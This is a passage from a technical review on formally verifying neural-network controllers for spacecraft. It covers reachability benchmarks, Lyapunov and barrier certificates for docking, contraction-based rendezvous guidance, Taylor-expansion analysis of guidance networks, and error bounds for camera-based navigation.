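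Some of the exits must have been real, because the region included states at its edge that were moving outward at about seven times the speed limit. So the failure is not evidence that the controller was unsafe. The team replaced the grid with a certificate, which did prove safe arrival.

### Results from the 2026 competition

Sasaki and colleagues ran all four tools on 12 benchmark problems, using the same hardware. The networks have fewer than 1,000 neurons, which is large enough for many spacecraft controllers. The table lists the problems closest to spacecraft control and the time each proof took. The quadcopter has 12 state variables, as many as a rigid spacecraft with full position and attitude motion.

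| Problem | State variables | Control steps | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Docking speed limit | 4 | 40 | Not proved | No result | Proved only for half the velocity range |
| Attitude control of a rigid body | 6 | 30 | 5 s | 3 s | 7 s |
| Quadcopter climb | 12 | 50 | 33 s | 58 min | Proved only for starting ranges 100 times narrower |

Docking remains unsolved even though it has the fewest variables and simple dynamics. In simulations the network appears to obey the speed limit, but CORA's enclosure "explodes over time". Sasaki and colleagues blame the nonlinear speed limit, the only one among the 12 problems. This is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because JuliaReach proved the same limit for lower starting speeds, and Mandal and colleagues had already replaced the square roots in the speed and distance calculations with linear constraints in 400 directions,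 which changes each speed or distance by at most about 0.003%.

The starting conditions leave little room for over-approximation. At the closest corner, 99 metres from the chief, the fastest permitted start is 0.396 m/s and the speed limit is 0.403 m/s, so an enclosure that is 0.007 m/s too wide there fails. Halving the velocity range increases this margin to about 0.205 m/s, which probably explains why JuliaReach then succeeded.

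The attitude result is encouraging but covers very few starting states. Each of the six variables starts in a range only 0.01 wide, and covering a range of 0.1 in each would take a million such boxes. The property is also weak. It only requires the body to avoid a particular combination of attitude and rotation for three seconds, so proving it does not show that the controller points accurately.

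Long sequences of steps are difficult too. In one benchmark, a controller must balance a pole on a moving cart, with a new command every 0.02 seconds for ten seconds. Over these 500 steps, CORA succeeded only after its team shrank each starting range to 40% of its original width. A five-minute lunar descent with ten commands per second would take 3,000 steps.

The way a network is trained can make it much easier to verify. For a robot that has to avoid an obstacle, the organisers supplied two networks of the same size. One was trained with ordinary reinforcement learning, and the other was trained on whole sets of states to make it robust. CORA took 412 seconds to verify the ordinary network and 2.3 seconds to verify the robust one. JuliaReach could verify only the robust one.

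A proof also depends on modelling the timing correctly. The other tools model the command as constant between samples, but immrax models the network as responding continuously. In a pendulum benchmark, the other three tools verified the controller and immrax found a violation. The competition report's summary table lists immrax's attitude result as a violation, but the accompanying text describes it as a proof. A spacecraft team would need to analyse the loop at the update rate of its flight computer.

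The tools prove, disprove and leave unsolved almost the same cases as in 2025, although JuliaReach has become two to four times faster on several problems.

### Rocket and Mars landings

ESA's studies applied reachability to landings, which last longer and have more complicated dynamics. Deimos' *AI4GNC Artificial intelligence techniques for GNC design, implementation, and verification* (2022) describes a reachability analysis of the RETALT-1 rocket stage, again for a purely vertical descent. The controller was a network trained by reinforcement learning for that simplified case. The team left the three-dimensional problem to future work because the analysis would first need a model of the stage's attitude.

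Deimos nevertheless rated the potential of reinforcement-learned guidance and control as high, partly because methods for validating neural networks exist.

ENAC developed a method to compute outer approximations of reachable sets for a nonlinear vehicle under neural control, and applied it to the simulated Mars landing from City, University of London's study. The method used a linear parameter-varying model, which is linear at any moment but has coefficients that change with quantities such as speed or altitude. If an engineer can bound those quantities, the model can enclose nonlinear motion while keeping most of the convenience of linear equations. Zenati gives no set sizes, horizons or computing times in the project summary, so readers cannot judge whether the enclosures were tight enough to support a landing requirement.

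The quadcopter benchmark suggests that 12 state variables do not by themselves rule out a three-dimensional landing proof. However, the quadcopter starts exactly level and not rotating, and the benchmark covers only five seconds. The full RETALT-1 landing would take about 30 seconds if the stage slowed at a constant rate, and its simulator includes wind, a flexible structure and the dynamics of the engine nozzle.

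## Lyapunov, barrier and contraction certificates

A certificate is a function of the state that proves safety or convergence if it satisfies certain inequalities. In reachability analysis, the enclosure of possible states can grow at every step of a flight. With a certificate, an engineer checks only one step from every state in a region, and the result holds for the whole flight because the same argument applies at each later step. The hard part is finding a suitable function.

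### Three sets of inequalities

A Lyapunov function $V$ behaves like stored energy that the loop gradually loses. It is zero at the target, positive everywhere else, and smaller after each step:

$$V(0) = 0, \qquad V(x) > 0 \ \text{ and } \ V(x^+) < V(x) \ \text{ for } x \neq 0,$$

where $x^+$ is the state one step after $x$. In continuous time, the last condition becomes $dV/dt < 0$.

For the one-state loop, $V = x^2$ is enough. Its rate of change is

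$$\frac{dV}{dt} = 2x\,\frac{dx}{dt} = \begin{cases} -2x^2 & \text{if } |x| \le 1, \\ 2|x|\,(|x| - 2) & \text{if } |x| > 1, \end{cases}$$

which is negative exactly when $|x|$ lies between 0 and 2. The certified region therefore matches the true region of attraction. With more state variables it is usually smaller, like the ellipsoids in the robustness analysis.

The decrease rate is a second metric. As long as $|x| \le 1.9$, $V$ falls at a rate of at least 10.5% of its current value per second, so a state starting at 1.9 is guaranteed to reach 1 within about 12 seconds. The real loop is faster, taking 2.3 seconds, because $V$ falls at the slowest rate only at the start.

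A barrier function $B$ proves safety without proving convergence. It is at most zero on the starting states and positive on the unsafe ones, and the loop can never carry it from one side to the other:

$$B(x) \le 0 \ \Rightarrow\ B(x^+) \le 0.$$

In the one-state loop, $B = x^2 - 4$ proves that a state starting within $|x| \le 2$ never leaves that range. A state starting at exactly 2 stays there.

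A reach-avoid certificate combines the two. It requires numbers $\alpha > \beta$ and $\varepsilon > 0$ such that

$$\begin{aligned} V(x) &\le \beta && \text{on the starting states}, \\ V(x) &\ge \alpha && \text{on the unsafe states}, \\ V(x) - V(x^+) &\ge \varepsilon && \text{wherever } V(x) \le \beta, \text{ outside the goal}. \end{aligned}$$

If $V$ starts below $\beta$, it can only decrease, so the state never becomes unsafe. $V$ cannot go below its minimum value $\psi$, so the state reaches the goal in at most $(\beta - \psi)/\varepsilon$ steps.

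For example, suppose the state in the half-second version of the one-state loop starts within $|x| \le 1.5$, the goal is $|x| \le 0.5$, and every state with $|x| \ge 1.6$ is unsafe. With $V = x^2$, $\beta$ is 2.25 and $V$ falls by at least 0.1875 per step outside the goal, so the state reaches the goal within 12 steps, though the longest actual trajectory takes three.

### k-induction and design for verification

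A docking spacecraft may move away from its target before it approaches, so a measure such as distance to the target may not decrease at every step. $k$-induction allows for this by analysing $k$ consecutive steps from an arbitrary state. The verifier joins $k$ copies of the controller and the vehicle model and searches for a $k$-step trajectory that violates the property.

Mandal and colleagues applied k-induction to the docking problem from the previous section. They set out to prove that after $k$ steps, either the distance or the speed has fallen by more than a fixed amount $\varepsilon$:

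$$|x_k| + |y_k| < |x_0| + |y_0| - \varepsilon \quad \text{or} \quad |\dot x_k| + |\dot y_k| < |\dot x_0| + |\dot y_0| - \varepsilon.$$

Adding absolute values instead of taking square roots keeps the problem piecewise linear, which Marabou needs. Since speed cannot fall below zero, the distance must decrease at some point.

The verification covered positions up to 25 metres from the chief along each axis and velocities up to 0.2 m/s. Dividing the subregions that timed out raised their number from 25 to 71. Marabou proved the property in all 71, with values of $k$ from 1 to 12. Half took less than two seconds each, but the slowest took 72 minutes. Subregions near the chief were the hardest to verify.

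This does not prove that the deputy will dock. A spacecraft on an elliptical path around the chief could pass a similar test without ever arriving, because its distance falls on the way in and its speed falls on the way out. The team would also have to prove that once the deputy moves toward the chief, it keeps getting closer, which they left to future work.

The original docking controller, with 256 neurons per hidden layer, failed even the first test. In many regions, Marabou found counterexamples for every $k$ the team tried. In one trajectory, the spacecraft started about 0.7 metres from the chief and moved steadily away for many steps before turning back.

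The team responded with design for verification, which means changing a component to make its properties easier to prove. They switched to the small ReLU network described in the previous section, removed two nonlinear inputs (the current speed and the speed limit), and changed the training reward to measure distance the same way as the property. From the same starting point, the new controller flew almost straight to the chief. Engineers can make such changes only before the design is final, so verification has to start during training.

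### Training a certificate against a verifier

Engineers can sometimes write down a certificate by hand, often starting from a vehicle's physical energy. Older automatic methods mostly handle polynomial equations, which rules out a ReLU network. Mandal, Amir and colleagues (2024), in *Formally Verifying Deep Reinforcement Learning Controllers with Lyapunov Barrier Certificates*, instead train a second neural network to serve as $V$. The method alternates between learning and checking:

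1. Reinforcement learning produces an initial controller.
2. Training adjusts the controller and the certificate together, penalising any sampled state that breaks one of the inequalities, until the penalty is zero.
3. Marabou searches the whole region for a state that breaks an inequality.
4. If it finds one, the program adds several nearby states to the training data and returns to step 2. Adding only the counterexample itself might lead the network to fix that one point and nothing around it.

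The loop ends when Marabou proves that no counterexample exists. Zero penalty in step 2 does not prove this, because the penalty covers only the sampled states. Marabou's proof applies only to the final controller, which differs from the one that reinforcement learning produced.

Each query is fairly small, with one copy of the controller, one step of the vehicle's motion and two copies of the certificate. A query that followed the spacecraft all the way to the chief would need 50 or more copies of the controller, because simulated approaches lasted at least 50 steps on average.

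### The docking proofs

Mandal and colleagues first compared controllers of different sizes, running 4,000 simulations of each. Networks with two hidden layers of 16, 32 or 64 neurons all docked in every run, but they obeyed the speed limit in 30%, 5% and 100% of runs, respectively. Docking was therefore easier to learn than obeying the speed limit, and network size alone did not predict how often a controller obeyed it.

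For the proofs, the team used a controller with two hidden layers of 20 neurons each and a certificate with two of 30 neurons each. The deputy starts at rest inside a square centred on the chief and has to enter the 0.7-metre docking square without breaking the speed limit or straying more than a metre beyond the starting square. Each trial had 12 hours to produce a verified controller and certificate.

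The basic method succeeded once in 25 trials, for the smallest square. Fixing $V$ in advance at $-10$ in the docking square and 1.2 on all unsafe states helped considerably. The network then had to learn only the values in between.

Chaining certificates helped even more. The first controller covers a small square. The second starts from a larger square and only has to reach a state that the first certificate covers, where the first controller takes over. The table gives the number of successful trials and their average time. For chains, the count is for the last stage, and the time includes the fastest run of each earlier stage.

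| Starting square | Basic certificate | Fixed goal and unsafe values | Chain of certificates |
|---|---|---|---|
| ±1 m | 1 of 5 (3.0 h) | 5 of 5 (1.4 h) | Not reported |
| ±2 m | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 (1.9 h) | Not reported |
| ±3 m | 0 of 5 | 2 of 5 (1.8 h) | 5 of 5, two stages (2.6 h) |
| ±4 m | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5, two stages (1.8 h) |
| ±5 m | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5, two stages (3.0 h) |
| ±11 m | Not reported | Not reported | 5 of 5, five stages (7.7 h) |

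A failed trial means the time ran out, not that the controller was unsafe. The fastest chain for the largest square took 5.7 hours, but its first stage succeeded in only two of five trials, so a team would have to run several attempts in parallel to match that time. The chain also requires the spacecraft to carry five controllers and evaluate the certificates on board to know when to switch.

This is a complete proof of safe arrival, but its time bound is too loose to be of much use. The certificate uses $\beta = 1$ and requires $V$ to fall by only $10^{-7}$ per step. Since $V$ is $-10$ in the docking square, the formula allows at least 110 million steps, or about three and a half years at the benchmark's rate of one step per second.

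Such a small required decrease also leaves almost no room for disturbances. The proof assumes exact thrust, perfect knowledge of the state and the simplified orbital equations. At a state where $V$ falls by only $10^{-7}$, a slightly weak thruster could make $V$ rise instead.

The discrete-time assumption matters less here. Thrust is constant during each step, so apart from tiny orbital effects, speed is highest at the beginning or end of the step, and the proof checks it at both times. The assumption that the deputy starts at rest is more restrictive, because a deputy arriving from 100 metres away would still be moving when it came within 11 metres. The certificate covers any moving state with $V \le \beta$, but the paper does not report how fast those states can be.

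The US Air Force Research Laboratory worked with the Stanford researchers on these proofs through STARS, a three-year programme on trustworthy satellite autonomy. In *The Safe Trusted Autonomy for Responsible Space Program*, Hobbs, Lyons and colleagues (2025) call the result state of the art but say it highlights the limits of current approaches, which handle only systems with few inputs and outputs and relatively simple dynamics. STARS also trained controllers for inspecting another satellite, and some of these controllers handle rotation as well as translation. To keep its neural controllers within safety limits, the programme relies mainly on onboard filters, many of them based on barrier functions.

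More recent work has progressed more in network size than in the number of state variables. The docking controller that Wang and colleagues analysed in 2026 has more than ten times as many neurons as the one in these proofs, but the same four states.

### Contraction

A Lyapunov function needs a target state, which a lander or a flyby spacecraft may not have until the end of its flight. Contraction analysis compares trajectories with each other instead. A loop contracts at rate $\lambda$ if the distance between any two of its trajectories satisfies

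$$\|x_1(t) - x_2(t)\| \le e^{-\lambda t}\,\|x_1(0) - x_2(0)\|.$$

If the planned trajectory is itself a trajectory of the contracting system, every other trajectory converges to it. A steady disturbance that pushes the state at a rate of $d$ shifts the state from the plan by at most $d/\lambda$ in the long run, where $\lambda$ is the contraction rate.

In the one-state loop, the gap between two trajectories shrinks at a rate of 1 while both are within $|x| \le 1$. The gap grows while both are between 1 and 2, even though both converge to zero. For example, the gap between trajectories starting at 1.5 and 1.6 grows from 0.1 to 0.16 in half a second.

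The test fails there because it uses ordinary distance. If we set $z = x$ for $|x| \le 1$, $z = 1/(2-x)$ for $1 < x < 2$, and $z = -1/(2+x)$ for $-2 < x < -1$, the loop becomes $dz/dt = -z$. The gap between two trajectories, measured in $z$, then shrinks at the same rate throughout $|x| < 2$. Finding such a measure for a real vehicle is as hard as finding a Lyapunov function.

### Meeting an interstellar object

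*Neural-Rendezvous* (Tsukamoto, Chung and colleagues, 2022) uses this idea to guide a spacecraft to an interstellar object such as 'Oumuamua. These objects pass at tens of kilometres per second on poorly known orbits, so the spacecraft has to update its plan with new measurements during the final approach. Solving the full optimisation each time would take too much computing power, so the team trained a network to imitate the solver.

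Training compares the network with the solver on the resulting trajectories as well as the commands. The designer also fixes the network's Lipschitz constant in advance, which limits how far its command can differ from the solver's. But with uncertain state estimates, this limit only leads to an error bound that grows exponentially with time, so the method adds a feedback correction.

The spacecraft first uses the network to calculate a desired trajectory that ends exactly at the chosen flyby point. Let $e$ be the difference between the actual position and the desired one. The controller tracks a combined position and velocity error $s$ and a Lyapunov function $V$:

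$$s = \frac{de}{dt} + \lambda e, \qquad V = m\,\|s\|^2,$$

where $m$ is the spacecraft's mass. (The paper allows a matrix in place of the number $\lambda$.) If $s$ goes to zero, $e$ shrinks at rate $\lambda$. At every moment, the controller chooses the command $u$ closest to the network's command $u_N$ that makes $V$ fall fast enough:

$$\text{minimise } \|u - u_N\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \frac{dV}{dt} \le -2\alpha V.$$

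This problem has an explicit solution, so the spacecraft needs no iterative solver. The formula leaves the network's command unchanged if it already satisfies the inequality, and otherwise adds the smallest correction needed to satisfy it.

Let $T$ be the time between switching on this controller and the encounter. If $\alpha \ne \lambda$, the expected miss distance satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{miss}] \;\le\; e^{-\lambda T}\|e_0\| \;+\; \frac{e^{-\lambda T} - e^{-\alpha T}}{\alpha - \lambda}\,s_0 \;+\; N,$$

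where $e_0$ and $s_0$ measure the errors at switch-on, and $N$ is the contribution of navigation errors. The first two terms die away exponentially. This is a bound on an average, so individual flights may miss by more. If the bound is 0.1 km, for instance, the probability of missing by more than 1 km is at most 10%, plus the probability that the assumptions fail.

Most of those assumptions concern navigation, which the proof takes as given:

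- The estimation errors are likely to stay in the range where the navigation filter works, and there a known function of time limits their expected size.
- Once the error is below a certain threshold at switch-on, it is likely to stay below it until the encounter.
- The spacecraft and the object stay close enough to their predicted paths that a small estimation error causes only a small change in the correction.

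The user must supply the probabilities for the first two, and the team derives the third partly from the others. If the expected estimation error stayed at a constant $c$, $N$ would approach $Lc/(m\alpha\lambda)$, where $L$ measures how strongly the correction reacts to estimation errors. Stronger feedback increases $\alpha$ and $\lambda$ but also $L$, so it cannot make up for poor navigation.

Tsukamoto and colleagues note that their stability results do not depend on the learning method. A badly trained network would mainly increase fuel use, because the controller would have to correct it more often. The proof assumes that the thrusters can deliver every correction, although the paper describes ways of adding thrust limits to the optimisation. Such a limit could make the inequality impossible to satisfy, much as the one-state loop cannot recover from states beyond 2.

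In simulations with 100 candidate objects, the expected error stayed within the bound for all of them, and the spacecraft came within 0.2 km of the target point for 99%. Each command took 0.8 milliseconds to compute. The method used about 5% more control effort than the optimiser it imitates and delivered the spacecraft almost as accurately.

### Letting a network choose only the gains

A more cautious design keeps a conventional control law and uses the network only to set its gains. If a proof by hand covers every gain the network can output, establishing stability requires no analysis of the network.

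Pirayeshshirazinezhad (2025), in *Explainable AI-Enhanced Supervisory Control for High-Precision Spacecraft Formation*, takes this approach for a proposed X-ray telescope made of two spacecraft flying a kilometre apart, one carrying the lens and the other the camera. To turn a spacecraft toward its target, the control law commands the torque

$$\tau = -k_1\,\mathrm{sign}(q_4)\,q_e - k_2\,q_4^2\,\omega,$$

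where $\omega$ is the angular velocity, and $q_e$ and $q_4$ are the vector and scalar parts of the quaternion that describes the pointing error. The network reads the initial attitude and rotation, along with a weight that says how much energy matters compared with accuracy. It then predicts the best values of $k_1$ and $k_2$, and also the energy and final error to expect, so an operator can see the likely cost before the manoeuvre begins.

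An energy function shows why the exact gains do not affect stability. With $J$ as the spacecraft's inertia matrix,

$$V = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\omega^{\top} J \omega + 2k_1(1 - |q_4|) \quad \text{gives} \quad \frac{dV}{dt} = -k_2\,q_4^2\,\|\omega\|^2.$$

For any positive $k_1$ and $k_2$, this energy never increases. The spacecraft cannot stay at rest with a pointing error, because the first term of the control law would start it turning. A designer can guarantee positive gains by ending the network with a function whose outputs are always positive.

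The gains have to stay constant during the manoeuvre, because raising $k_1$ partway through would increase $V$ and invalidate the proof. In this design the network sets the gains from the initial state, which avoids the problem.

The mission also needs much more than stability. The lens and camera have to stay aligned to less than a millimetre, and before that, the 99th percentile of the pointing error has to be below 0.18 degrees. The proof covers neither requirement and assumes perfect measurements and no disturbing torques. Pirayeshshirazinezhad relies on random simulation to assess performance with noise and disturbances.

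## Taylor expansion of trajectories flown by a guidance network

The proofs in the previous sections mostly cover short manoeuvres with few state variables. A Taylor expansion can describe much longer flights, including an interplanetary transfer of more than four years. It replaces repeated simulation with a polynomial that maps a small change in the starting state to the resulting change at arrival. The polynomial can be very accurate near the planned trajectory, but it is an approximation, not a sound bound.

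### Training on optimal trajectories

A G&CNET trained by behavioural cloning may need hundreds of thousands of optimal trajectories, and solving for each one separately would take too long. For some problems, engineers can instead use backward generation of optimal examples. Optimal control theory adds variables called costates, which determine the best thrust at every moment, but it is hard to find costates that bring the vehicle to its target. Once engineers have one solution, they change its final costates slightly and integrate the equations backward in time. Each run produces another optimal trajectory to the same target from a different starting state. Holt and colleagues generated each of their datasets this way in seconds, and training a network then took one to three hours.

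All the examples inherit the weaknesses of the first solution. For the comet landing described in the first section, the first solution was a 15.7-hour trajectory that was only locally optimal. The network trained by reinforcement learning, without examples, found a different trajectory that took 11.6 hours and used slightly less fuel.

### Command error, cost and miss distance

Training minimises the error in each command, but the extra propellant or flight time compared with the optimum, and the errors in position and velocity at arrival, matter more to a mission. The position error at arrival is called the miss distance.

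Errors in flight time or propellant use have to be read together with errors at arrival, because a trajectory can use less propellant than the optimum and still miss the arrival conditions. On a simulated transfer from the asteroid belt, Holt and colleagues' cloned network took 5 days longer than the optimal 4.5 years, a loss of 0.3%, and arrived at a slightly lower speed. On a transfer to Mars, another cloned network used 14.5 kg less propellant than the optimum but arrived at 1.5 km/s relative to the planet, above the limit of 1 km/s.

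Engineers can also train a network directly on the arrival error. In *Closing the gap*, Origer and Izzo (2024) calculate how each weight of a cloned network affects the final state of the simulated flight, then adjust the weights to bring that state closer to the target. This reduced the final error of an orbital transfer by 99% for a single trajectory and 70% for a batch of 500. For a landing, it reduced the position error by 98–99% but the velocity error by only 40–44%.

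### From a simulation to a polynomial

A simulation of the closed loop from one starting state gives one final state. If the starting state changes by $\delta x_0$, the state at time $t$ changes by approximately

$$\delta x(t) \approx \sum_{1 \le |\alpha| \le k} c_\alpha(t)\,\delta x_0^{\alpha}.$$

Each term multiplies some of the initial deviations together, up to $k$ at a time. For two variables and $k = 2$, the terms contain $\delta_1$, $\delta_2$, $\delta_1^2$, $\delta_1\delta_2$ and $\delta_2^2$. With $k = 1$, the expansion is an ordinary linearisation. The coefficients $c_\alpha$ satisfy differential equations called variational equations, which the software integrates along with the trajectory.

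In the one-state loop, every trajectory that starts between 1 and 2 first moves along the flat section of the command and then passes $x = 1$. After that, the state is $e^{-t}/(2 - x_0)$. For a start at $1.5 + \delta$, the expansion is

$$x(t) = 2e^{-t}\,(1 + 2\delta + 4\delta^2 + 8\delta^3 + \dots).$$

The kink at $x = 1$ can make this expansion wrong. From a start at 1.95, the series at two seconds converges to 2.7, but the true state is 1.63. The nominal trajectory has passed the kink by then, while the one from 1.95 has not, and the derivatives at 1.5 don't capture this difference. This is another reason to choose smooth functions over ReLU. Smooth networks can still cause difficulty because the optimal throttle often jumps between off and full power. The network must approximate the jump with a steep slope, which can shrink the range over which the series converges.

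### Expanding at an event

In their 2018 quadcopter study, Izzo and colleagues expanded trajectories at fixed times. This suits a vehicle that ends in a hover, but the time a lander takes to reach the ground depends on where it starts. A requirement on the lander's speed at 1 km altitude applies to the event of reaching that altitude, which has no fixed time.

*Certifying Guidance & Control Networks*, by Sebastien Origer, Dario Izzo and colleagues at ESA, deals with this in three steps:

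1. The software integrates the nominal trajectory until the event and expands the final state in both the initial deviations and the flight time.
2. It substitutes this polynomial into the equation that defines the event, such as "altitude equals 1 km", and inverts the result. This gives the change in arrival time as a polynomial in the initial deviations.
3. It puts the arrival time back into the first polynomial. The result gives the state at the event without any reference to time.

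If the event in the one-state loop is $x$ reaching 0.5, the arrival time is

$$t^* = \ln 4 + 2\delta + 2\delta^2 + \tfrac{8}{3}\delta^3 + \dots$$

For a start at 1.6, these terms give 1.609 seconds, which matches the exact answer to three decimal places.

The inversion works only if the trajectory crosses the event surface at an angle. If a lander's path just touches the event altitude of 1 km before climbing, a slightly higher path never reaches that altitude, so no polynomial can give its arrival time.

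### Estimating where the series converges

A Taylor series usually converges only within some distance of its starting point, called the radius of convergence. The team estimates it with the Cauchy-Hadamard theorem:

$$R = \frac{1}{\displaystyle\limsup_{k \to \infty}\ \max_{|\alpha| = k} \left|c_\alpha \sqrt{\alpha!/k!}\,\right|^{1/k}}.$$

With one variable, the estimated radius of convergence is the inverse of the $k$-th root of the $k$-th coefficient, so large coefficients at high order produce a small radius.

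The theorem is exact for an infinite series, but software has to stop at a finite order. In the one-state loop, the true radius for the arrival time is 0.5, which extends exactly to $x_0 = 2$, the edge of the region of attraction. The estimated radius is 0.71 at order 4 and still 0.65 at order 8, where it includes starting points up to 2.15. A trajectory starting at 2.1 diverges, but the eighth-order polynomial gives an arrival time of 6.4 seconds.

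Acciarini, Lloyd and colleagues (2024), in *Nonlinear Propagation of Non-Gaussian Uncertainties*, tested the estimate on seven periodic orbits without control. Errors stayed very small for deviations within the estimated radius. They therefore consider the estimate a good proxy, but warn that it is still an approximation when the series is truncated.

Even the true radius of convergence does not determine how large the error is after eight terms. It is also little help in judging whether a requirement holds, because a series can converge to an unsafe touchdown speed. A small radius does not show that the network fails outside it. For example, the series for tanh around zero stops converging at about 1.57, although tanh is smooth for all real inputs.

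### From uncertain starts to a probability

An engineer who knows the distribution of starting states can calculate the mean arrival state by averaging each term of the polynomial:

$$\mathbb{E}[\delta x_e] \approx \sum_{1 \le |\alpha| \le k} c_\alpha\,\mathbb{E}[\delta x_0^{\alpha}].$$

The averages on the right are called moments, and they depend only on the starting distribution. For a deviation spread uniformly between $-a$ and $a$, the average of $\delta^k$ is $a^k/(k+1)$ for even $k$ and zero for odd $k$. For other distributions, the derivatives of the moment-generating function give the moments. Squaring the polynomial before averaging gives the covariance, which describes the spread.

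If the one-state loop's starting state is uniformly distributed between 1.4 and 1.6, its mean arrival time is 1.393 seconds, slightly later than the nominal 1.386. The mean shifts because a higher start delays arrival more than a start lower by the same amount advances it. Linearisation would miss this shift.

For uncontrolled orbits, Acciarini and colleagues compared their results with 10 million random simulations. The relative error in the first three moments stayed below 1% over a full orbit, and the polynomial took orders of magnitude less computing time than the simulations.

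### The transfer, the landing and the drone race

The ESA team applied the method to three cloned networks with 2,435 to 2,788 parameters. The last column of the table gives the number of equations the software would integrate if every state variable were uncertain, calculated with a formula from Acciarini and colleagues.

| Case | State variables | Flight time | Event | Order | Equations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
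| Interplanetary transfer | 6 | About 4.6 years | Sphere of influence of the target planet | 8 | 18,018 |
| Landing on the asteroid Psyche | 7 | Minutes to hours | 1 km above the surface | 8 | 45,045 |
| Drone race | 16 | Seconds | Plane of a square gate | 7 | 3.9 million |

Memory and computing time limited the order of the expansion, although the team does not report run times. The team considers the transfer network able to handle initial errors of 3 million km in position and 0.3 km/s in velocity, and the landing network able to handle errors of 3 km, 1 m/s and 65 kg in spacecraft mass. The convergence estimates behind the analysis change one variable at a time, so they do not show what happens when several are wrong together.

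The team compared these estimates with 10,000 random simulations for each variable. In every case, the network tolerated larger deviations than the estimated radius. The team argues that this must always be so, because beyond the network's limit the vehicle misses the event and the series cannot converge. This reasoning applies only to the true radius, and the one-state loop shows that a truncated estimate can be too large. The argument also fails for the landing requirement, because a badly guided lander still reaches 1 km altitude before hitting the asteroid.

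The landing requirement was a speed of at most 15 m/s at 1 km altitude in at least 95% of cases, with an initial mass uncertainty of 5%. The calculated mean velocity corresponds to a speed of 10.5 m/s, with a standard deviation of about 2 m/s in that direction. The team assumed that velocities at 1 km were normally distributed, drew samples from that distribution and found that 98% of the samples met the limit.

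This percentage depends heavily on the assumed distribution. The mean and covariance alone guarantee about 84%, which is too low to meet the requirement. But mass was the only uncertain quantity and had firm limits. If the velocity changed linearly with mass, it would never exceed about 14 m/s, and every case would pass. According to the paper, better statistical tools are available. Evaluating the polynomial over the range of masses would avoid assuming a normal distribution.

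### Later extensions

In *High-order expansion of Neural Ordinary Differential Equations flows*, Izzo, Origer and colleagues (2025) automated the method and applied it to more problems, expanding to order 4. They call the coefficients at the event "event transition tensors". The calculations usually finished within minutes because they treated only a few variables as uncertain.

One of the new cases was a cloned network approaching comet 67P. The spacecraft's speed at an altitude of 250 metres had to be at most 0.5 m/s in 99% of cases, given initial errors of 25 metres in each position coordinate and 0.1 kg in mass. The expansion predicted a speed below 0.23 m/s in 99.76% of cases. For the drone, with initial errors of 0.5 metres and 1 m/s, it predicted that 98.1% of flights would pass within 10 cm of the gate's centre.

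The expansion in the comet study covered only errors present at the start. In Holt and colleagues' test, a similar network never reached its target once navigation errors changed every five minutes, although the two studies used different targets, so their percentages are not directly comparable. Adding a new set of position and velocity errors to the expansion every five minutes for 15.7 hours would introduce more than 1,100 variables.

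The number of terms grows quickly with each added variable. *Efficient Nonlinear Uncertainty Quantification for Spaceflight Leveraging Nonlinear Expansions* (2026) gives the count for $N$ variables and order $j$ as $\binom{N+j}{N} - 1$. Expanding in all 2,500 of the comet network's weights and its seven states would require about 3.1 million terms per output, even at order 2. The paper suggests keeping higher-order terms only in directions that matter physically. *Analytical Confidence Boundaries for Non-Gaussian Uncertainty in Perturbed Spacecraft Dynamics* (2026) addresses the later step of calculating higher moments from the polynomial without sampling. Both papers concern spacecraft motion in general, but their methods could also apply to a control loop with a smooth neural network.

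The 2025 study also modelled the small satellite Juventas descending without thrust to the asteroid moon Dimorphos, using a network to represent the irregular gravity of the larger asteroid nearby. According to the expansion, with starting errors of up to 3.5 metres in two directions, 90% of landings would be within 2.6 metres of the planned point.

Izzo and colleagues describe the comet result as certifying the requirement, but they also say that rigorously proving the expansion's accuracy remains an open problem in general. They relied on random simulations to confirm that order 4 was accurate enough. The Taylor models used in reachability analysis could supply the missing error bound, but would require more computation. Acciarini and colleagues caution that such a bound may be too loose to be useful.

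### Tests on real drones

G&CNETs have already flown on quadcopters, which, like spacecraft, have limited computing power. In their earlier review of neural guidance, Izzo and colleagues describe networks with three hidden layers of 120 neurons that sent commands directly to the motors. A small Parrot drone ran such a network 450 times a second on a processor similar to one that ESA has flown on its OPS-SAT satellite. Holt and colleagues report that a reinforcement-learned system based on G&CNETs won a drone racing tournament in 2025.

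The early flights exposed errors in the vehicle model. In flights from one hover to another, turning forces missing from the model made the drone dive and overshoot its target. The researchers reduced these errors by measuring the difference between expected and actual forces in flight and giving it to the network as an additional input. A Taylor expansion can include such a force as an uncertain parameter, but only if the engineer knows to put it in the model. The 2025 drone analysis predicted simulated flights. Its results agreed with random simulations, but both used the same vehicle model, so the agreement does not test that model.

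## Error bounds for camera-based navigation

Most of the guarantees in the previous sections assume that the vehicle's true state is known or that the navigation error stays within given limits. On a spacecraft that navigates by camera, a neural network helps produce the state estimate, so those limits need separate evidence. Engineers can bound the network's output over a set of images, calibrate an error bound on images with known answers, or check whether a navigation filter's errors match its stated uncertainty. All three methods depend on how closely the test images resemble those the camera will take in flight.

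### From an image to a navigation estimate

Hinz, Parreira and colleagues (2023), in *AIVIONIC*, describe an ESA-funded navigation system for approaching the dead satellite Envisat, from 50 metres down to half a metre. It works in four stages:

1. A detection network finds the satellite and passes on a cropped image.
2. A second network finds keypoints, which are chosen landmarks on the satellite, and passes on their pixel coordinates.
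3. A geometric solver finds the pose (relative position and attitude) that would make a 3D model's keypoints appear at those pixels.
4. A navigation filter combines the pose with other sensor data and a model of the motion. It passes on the estimated state and a covariance, a matrix that describes how large the errors are likely to be.

Some systems skip the third stage. In *Digital and Robotic Twinning for Validation of Proximity Operations and Formation Flying* (Ahmed, Bates and colleagues, 2025), the network produces a heatmap for each keypoint, showing how likely the keypoint is to lie at each pixel. The software converts each heatmap into a location and a covariance and passes both directly to the filter.

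The solver works backward from the projection equation

$$y_k = \pi(R\,Y_k + t),$$

where $Y_k$ is the position of keypoint $k$ on the satellite, $R$ and $t$ are the relative rotation and position, $\pi$ is the camera's projection and $y_k$ is the resulting pixel. Small pixel errors can have large effects on distance. Suppose two keypoints are one metre apart, side by side, and the camera's focal length is 1,000 pixels. At 10 metres, they appear 100 pixels apart. If the network places them 99 pixels apart, the estimated distance is wrong by 10 cm, whereas moving both keypoints one pixel sideways shifts the estimate by only 1 cm. At 20 metres, the same one-pixel error in separation changes the distance by about 40 cm.

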